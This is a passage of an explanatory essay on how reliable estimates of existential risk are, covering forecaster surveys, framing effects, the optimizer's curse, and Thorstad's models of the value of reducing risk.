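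Metaculus forecasts are not always consistent with each other. On the page for a question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, a related forecast from only 76 people gives a 2% chance that AI will cut the population below 5,000 before 2100. That is twice the 1% forecast for extinction from all causes. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a larger mismatch in earlier figures, which were 0.3% for extinction and either 3.66% or 12.16% for a population fall of more than 95%, depending on how Metaculus combined the forecasts. These figures could both be right if survivors usually recover, but Metaculus forecasters more recently gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million, roughly a 95% fall. Multiplying that 22% by the earlier figures for a 95% fall gives a 0.8% to 2.7%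 chance of extinction, which is well above 0.3% and fairly close to the later 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. If AI can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one from AI. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median for a catastrophe from AI is 2%. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was 30% of their median for catastrophe. Applying that ratio to the 15% would give a 4.5% chance of extinction, though the panel did not estimate extinction.

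People who work on existential risk give much higher totals. In a February 2026 survey, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Most people at such an event have already decided that the risk is large enough to work on.

Hearing an argument can change people's estimates of the risk within an hour or so. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Newcomers changed their estimates most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. People with settled, well-founded estimates would not have moved so far, though some of the audience may have learned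 something.

### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, they gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X". The medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

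titotal attributes this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 100, while odds suggest lotteries. The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it cannot show which of them mattered more. Either way, at least one set of answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could matter. If changing the format cut the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude instead of six, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

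A wish to seem modest can also push estimates up. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes is asked how likely Yellowstone is to erupt in the next 50 years. He feels it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People who know little about an event can often still be nearly certain that it won't happen.

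### The optimizer's curse

In June 2026 titotal published a four-step simulation in which ranking the threats is enough to exaggerate the largest one. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. The top item in a ranking of noisy estimates tends to be overestimated, because errors helped put it there.

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few large ones. The smallest allowed value is 1 in 10 million. The chance that a threat exceeds some probability *x* is 10⁻⁷/*x*, so threats above 1 in 100,000 are ten times rarer than threats above 1 in a million.
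2. Multiply each true probability by a random error of 10^*z*, where *z* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 68% of the estimates then land within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as common as underestimates. Cap any result above 100%.
3. Rank the estimates and compare the top one with its true value. In one run the top threat seemed to have a probability of 6.64%, when its true probability was 0.00002%.
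4. Repeat this thousands of times. The median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold.

The size of this result follows almost directly from the inputs. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, that is an overestimate by a factor of about 100,000. The true probabilities vary much less, so the threat with the largest upward error nearly always gets the highest estimate. With only 10 threats, the median overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000.

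Critics on the forum where he published it objected to these inputs. One said that the true risks typically spanned two orders of magnitude while the errors spanned eight, so the parameters fully explained the result. Another pointed out that the model practically excludes large risks. Under its assumptions, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000. Someone who starts from those assumptions will regard any estimate of 10% as a mistake, whatever the evidence for it.

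In reply, titotal reran the model with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a flatter power law, which lets the true risks differ much more. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Assuming he kept the same minimum value, these settings give about a 27% chance that at least one threat truly exceeds 1%, so the rerun partly addresses the complaint about excluded risks. He defended wide errors by noting that answers to some survey questions differ by 11 orders of magnitude.

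The model also leaves out correlation between errors, and titotal accepts that including it would probably weaken the curse. An error that inflates every estimate equally does not change how the threats rank. Such errors seem common, since tournament participants who gave high figures for AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war. But a shared tendency to overestimate would still inflate the total, because it would inflate every part of it.

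The simulation also leaves out evidence, since nobody in it investigates a threat after ranking it. One critic argued that several people identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that recent tests of AI systems have added to the evidence. In titotal's view, debate cannot correct estimates of extinction the way experiments correct a scientific theory, and he cites the tournament's failure to change minds. He contrasts the field with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. He found no comparable correction in estimates of existential risk.

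The curse is real, but the factor of 50,000 in titotal's summary depends on guesses about the things in dispute, as he partly acknowledges. Dividing Ord's total by that factor would also be a mistake, because removing his AI figure altogether would still leave about 9%. To bring the total down much further, a critic would also have to cut Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for miscellaneous and unforeseen risks.

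### Whether the numbers are usable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that no forecaster can supply one.

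Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI for forecasters to extrapolate from it. Extrapolation may be unreliable even with plentiful data. titotal took a trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the death of everybody, which gave a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. A slight downward bend in the trend would make that probability at least 1,000 times smaller. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids using the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

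Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of small risks, because exaggerating such risks barely affects ordinary scores. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than *ε*, which they set at 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a share *ε* of events falls below this floor. The forecaster loses about *ε* on each of those events under the logarithmic scoring rule, so the average loss over all events is about *ε*². Luck makes the average score over *N* events vary by about √(0.1/*N*). To detect the loss, this variation must be much smaller than *ε*², which requires *N* to be on the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or 100 million forecasts.

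That calculation assumes a test covering all sorts of events. A test with only very unlikely events would expose the fault much sooner. Somebody who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent one-in-a-million events should expect about ten to happen, but will almost certainly see none. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but they couldn't be sure that the same people exaggerate the risk of extinction.

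Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy meant to handle uncertainty should also work if the risk is high.

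Defenders of rough numbers add that people have to make decisions, and that a decision made without a number still relies on an unstated guess about the odds. The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this case, arguing that made-up statistics can be better than none. His critic titotal replies that even someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania knows it lies between about ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong a guess can be, but that the probability of extinction has no such lower limit.

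Some decisions do not require a precise estimate of the risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify substantial spending on AI safety, so a government could act without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But the graduates' two answers, 5% and 1 in 15 million, differ by a factor of 750,000, and few expensive policies would be worth their cost at both probabilities.

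## What the total means for choosing what to work on

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a higher total often makes work on existential risk less valuable. This may seem surprising, since people usually take more trouble over likely dangers than unlikely ones. His argument builds on a model that Ord devised and Thomas Adamczewski set out at greater length.

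### When the risk never falls

Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v*, that every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Weighting each century by the chance that humanity survives to the end of it gives the expected value of the future:

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At Ord's one in six this is 5*v*, and at 1% it is 99*v*.

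Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by *δ* without changing later risks. If humanity survives this century, the century is worth *v* and the future after it is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The cut raises the probability of survival by *δ*, so the gain is *δv*/*r*.

| Risk in every century | Gain from a one-point cut | Gain from a 10% proportional cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.06*v* | 0.1*v* |
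| 1% | *v* | 0.1*v* |

A one-point cut in risk is worth about 17 times less to somebody who accepts Ord's total than to somebody who puts the total at 1%, because in the first person's view humanity would probably not last long enough to benefit much. A proportional cut removes more risk when the total is higher, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Which comparison matters depends on how hard the cuts are. Getting from 17% to 16% is probably easier than getting from 1% to zero, which favours the proportional comparison. A higher total doesn't make the work more valuable in either comparison.

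The model also greatly reduces some very large estimates of the value of cutting existential risk. Bostrom calculated that a cut of one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming a billion people on Earth for a billion years. If the risk stays at one in six per century and the cut affects only this century, the gain is 60 lives for the same population size.

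Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), a later version of the paper, tests other assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% proportional cut is worth 4.5*v* at a risk of 20% and 49,950*v* at 0.2%, so growth makes a high estimate count even more against working to reduce risk. Without that growth, even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only 0.56*v* at a risk of 20%.

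One critic thought these growth rates were too low, because a civilisation that spread through space could soon make each century worth vastly more than the present one. If every later century were worth a million times *v*, a one-point cut in risk would be worth about 50,000*v*, even if the risk stayed at one in six per century. The constant-risk model limits how many centuries humanity can expect, but not how much each could be worth. The future could also be smaller than the model assumes. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion more births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman.

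### When the danger passes

In the entry on total risk, Aird also asked how the risk will change over time, and the answer can reverse the result. Many people who give high estimates believe in a time of perils, a period of high risk that ends in lasting safety if humanity survives it. Ord calls the safe state existential security. In the simplest case, the risk is *r* this century and a much lower *q* in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*q*, and reducing this century's risk by *δ* gains *δv*/*q*. The figures below use a *q* of 0.01%.

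| Risk this century | Gain from a one-point cut | Gain from a 10% proportional cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 100*v* | 167*v* |
| 1% | 100*v* | 10*v* |

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is now equally valuable at either level of risk, but cutting it by a fixed share is worth nearly 17 times more at the higher level. A higher total therefore strengthens the case for working on existential risk, at least for efforts that remove a fixed share of it.

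The danger also has to pass soon. If it lasts *N* centuries, people who survive this one still have to survive the other *N* − 1, which multiplies most of the gain by (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards, Thorstad values a 10% proportional cut at 160*v* if the period lasts two centuries, 27*v* for ten, 3*v* for twenty and 0.1*v* for fifty. By the same formula, if the period lasts 18 centuries or more, a proportional cut is worth less when the risk is one in six than when it is 1%.

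### Reasons to expect a time of perils, and Thorstad's doubts

Ord argues that a risk of one in six per century cannot go on for long. Humanity would have a 2.6% chance of surviving 20 such centuries, so it must either bring the risk down or die out. That is true, but it doesn't show which will happen. Thorstad adds that people who give high estimates usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful.

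Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. He considers one form of wisdom, greater unity among nations. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to act for everyone would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas cutting the risk from one in six to 0.01% means dividing it by about 1,700.

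Leopold Aschenbrenner based a more precise argument on a model of economic growth. In this model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he has several objections. Consumption drives the risk in the model, while the dangers that worry Ord most come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but real countries spend too little because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born.

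Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these risks make up very little of Ord's total. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take over the Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". A critic replied that space settlements would protect better against pandemics, because a pathogen would have to reach Mars unnoticed and then spread between sealed habitats.

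Thorstad leaves AI to a footnote because, he says, it raises too many questions for one paper. When Riley Harris published a summary of the argument, one commenter objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. On this view, the arrival of superhuman AI is a danger humanity faces once. If the first such systems are safe, they could stop dangerous successors, detect new pathogens and enforce treaties indefinitely. Another commenter thought Thorstad was right to leave out a claim that was so far from being proven.

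The omission is serious because so much of Ord's total comes from AI. But safe AI alone would not be enough. If the remaining risk of about 9% continued in every later century, a one-point cut today would be worth only 0.11*v*. The AI systems would also have to reduce the other risks.

### How sure anyone needs to be

Nobody has to be certain of a time of perils for it to matter. Let *p* be the probability that the risk falls to *q* after this century, and suppose it otherwise stays at *r*. The gain from a cut is

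*δv*[*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/*r*].

With a risk of one in six now and 0.01% later, a one-point cut is worth about 10*v* if *p* is 10%, and 1.1*v* if *p* is 1%. If *p* is one in 100,000, the cut is worth 0.06*v*, the same as if *p* were zero. Critics therefore say that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are extremely confident that the risk will not fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Thorstad replies that a loss of several orders of magnitude still matters, because other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, weaken the case for longtermism further.

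Critics also reject constant risk because survival is evidence of lower risk. A civilisation that has lasted 79 centuries probably didn't face a 10% risk in each of them, so it should expect a lower risk in the 80th. This is a good reason to expect risk estimates to fall, but it doesn't establish a time of perils.

Suppose humanity is equally likely to live in a fragile world, with a risk of one in three every century, or a sturdy one, with a risk of 0.01%. The average risk is one in six. After ten centuries, survivors would estimate their risk at only 0.6%, even though the risk in each world had stayed the same. Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly *v* in either world, so it is worth *v* overall. Multiplying the average risk by the average future instead gives more than 800*v*. That figure is too high because the fragile world has nearly all the risk but little future to save.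 The formula with *p* is valid only if a dangerous century can lead to a safe future, and Thorstad's critics have to argue for that separately.

### Removing one risk while the others remain

Most people work on a single danger, so the other dangers limit what they can achieve. On Ord's figures, removing the AI risk entirely would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century without an existential catastrophe by about 9 percentage points, from 82% to 91%. The gain is less than the full 10 points of AI risk because, in some of the futures where AI would have caused a catastrophe, something else would still cause one. If the other risks totalled 50%, removing the AI risk would add only 5 points.

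That effect is modest within one century but can be huge over many. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds a constant total risk from all causes to a calculation by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its value, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, each year of life saved cost between $18 and $50.

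| Total risk per century | Cost per life-year if the cut lasts for ever | Cost per life-year if it lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities cost about $100 per life-year. Only the estimate that assumes a low total risk and a permanent effect is cheaper. But this result also assumes that the risk stays constant. If the total risk fell to 0.01% after this century, a risk reduction lasting one century would cost between $28 and $79 per life-year in the same model, whether this century's total was 1% or 20%.

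### What the size of a risk leaves out

A larger risk isn't necessarily a better one to work on. The good an extra dollar does equals the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it the dollar removes. That share depends on tractability (how readily effort reduces the risk) and neglectedness (how little effort it already receives). Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war, so an extra dollar would do more good on nuclear war only if it removed a share of the risk more than 100 times as large. That is conceivable because the nuclear field recently lost its largest funder, but showing it would require evidence about particular projects.

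In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird drew tentative career advice from Ord's table. In 2020, 80,000 Hours recommended seven problems to work on. Four were specific: AI, biological risks, nuclear security and extreme climate change. The other three were research on global priorities, building the effective altruism movement and improving how institutions make decisions. Ord rated miscellaneous and unforeseen human-made risks well above nuclear war and climate change, so Aird suggested putting more weight on the three broad approaches. These might help with many dangers at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

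He also suggested that 80,000 Hours write about particular neglected risks. He thought dystopias probably deserved more attention than longtermists gave them, as did other environmental damage if Ord's figure for it was right. He put all of this as questions because Ord's figures estimate the size of each risk, not how much anyone can do about it. That caution matters most for the broad approaches, which are attractive because they might help with every risk but are hard to evaluate for the same reason.

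### Whether to trust the top of the ranking

The optimizer's curse can distort the ranking of risks as well as their estimated size. Another of titotal's simulations had 50 well-studied threats, with estimates typically within a factor of 10 of the truth, and 50 speculative ones, with estimates typically within a factor of 100. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times more dangerous than the top well-studied one, but the well-studied one was actually four times more dangerous. The apparent gap is larger than the hundredfold gap between Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war, so titotal thinks Ord could keep his estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger.

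That conclusion depends on whether one compares medians or averages. Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing any evidence a person expects a threat to have a probability of about 1 in 100,000, give or take a factor of 10. They then read Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, which they trust to within a factor of 100, and 0.1% for nuclear war, which they trust to within a factor of 10. If all these errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the person's median estimates become about 1 in 16,000 for AI and 1 in 10,000 for nuclear war, so nuclear war ranks higher. But their averages are about 1 in 1,900 for AI and 1 in 2,700 for nuclear war, because the AI estimate has a longer upper tail. Someone who wants to do the most good in expectation should use the averages, by which AI still ranks slightly higher.

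Once the gap is that small, differences in tractability and neglectedness could easily decide which risk to work on. titotal calls it crazy to put all one's effort into a single existential risk given how little anyone knows. This is sensible advice for a whole community, since the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. An individual still has to choose, and their skills may matter more than how the risks rank.

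### The case from people alive now

All the calculations in *v* count future generations. Scott Alexander argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that most work on existential risk can be justified without counting them, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill the reader and everyone the reader knows. By his reckoning, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing everyone's death is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for about $30 million. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve a much better chance than that.

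By the same reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. At $5,000 per life, roughly what it cost to save one with bed nets in 2021, that is worth $400 billion. This calculation doesn't depend on the total risk or on whether we live in a time of perils. Thorstad accepts that his arguments do little against projects cheap enough to be justified this way.

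Some people who work on AI safety go further and say that a 1% chance of extinction from AI within their lifetimes is reason enough to work on it. Others reply that a problem's importance is not enough without a plan to reduce it, and that careless work on AI or pathogens could increase the danger. The period also matters, because at a constant rate, a one-in-six risk over a century is only about 7% over the next 40 years, and many people alive today will die of other causes before the century ends.

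Leaving out future people also changes which disasters matter most. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and thought the second many times worse because nobody would come afterwards. For somebody who counts only the present generation, the second is about 1% worse. Such a person should care nearly as much about disasters that leave survivors as about extinction, and most forecasters think disasters that leave survivors are far more likely.

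MacAskill replied to Alexander that the agreement between the two views is fragile. If progress in AI slowed down, people who had joined for the sake of the present generation might leave. Others might decide that the benefits of AI to people alive now were worth a small risk of extinction, and try to speed up its development. They would also have less reason to worry about AI locking in bad values for the distant future, where MacAskill thinks much of the expected loss lies.

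Fodor gave three reasons why it matters whether the figure is 1% or 17%, even if 1% is enough to justify action. First, Ord's claim that this is a uniquely dangerous moment in history needs a risk that is too high to sustain, not just worrying. Second, people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so those who give warnings lose credibility if they exaggerate, as Ord himself says. Third, people need to know roughly how the risks compare to divide their efforts sensibly.

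Fodor's estimates would justify spending far less on preventing extinction than Ord's. If catastrophe means that everybody dies, and each life is valued at $5,000, removing Ord's 10% risk from AI would be worth $4 trillion, counting only people alive today. Removing Fodor's 0.05% risk would be worth $20 billion. For engineered pandemics, Fodor's estimate of 0.0002% would justify spending only about $80 million to prevent extinction. The case for spending more would rest on pandemics that kill millions, which are much more likely.
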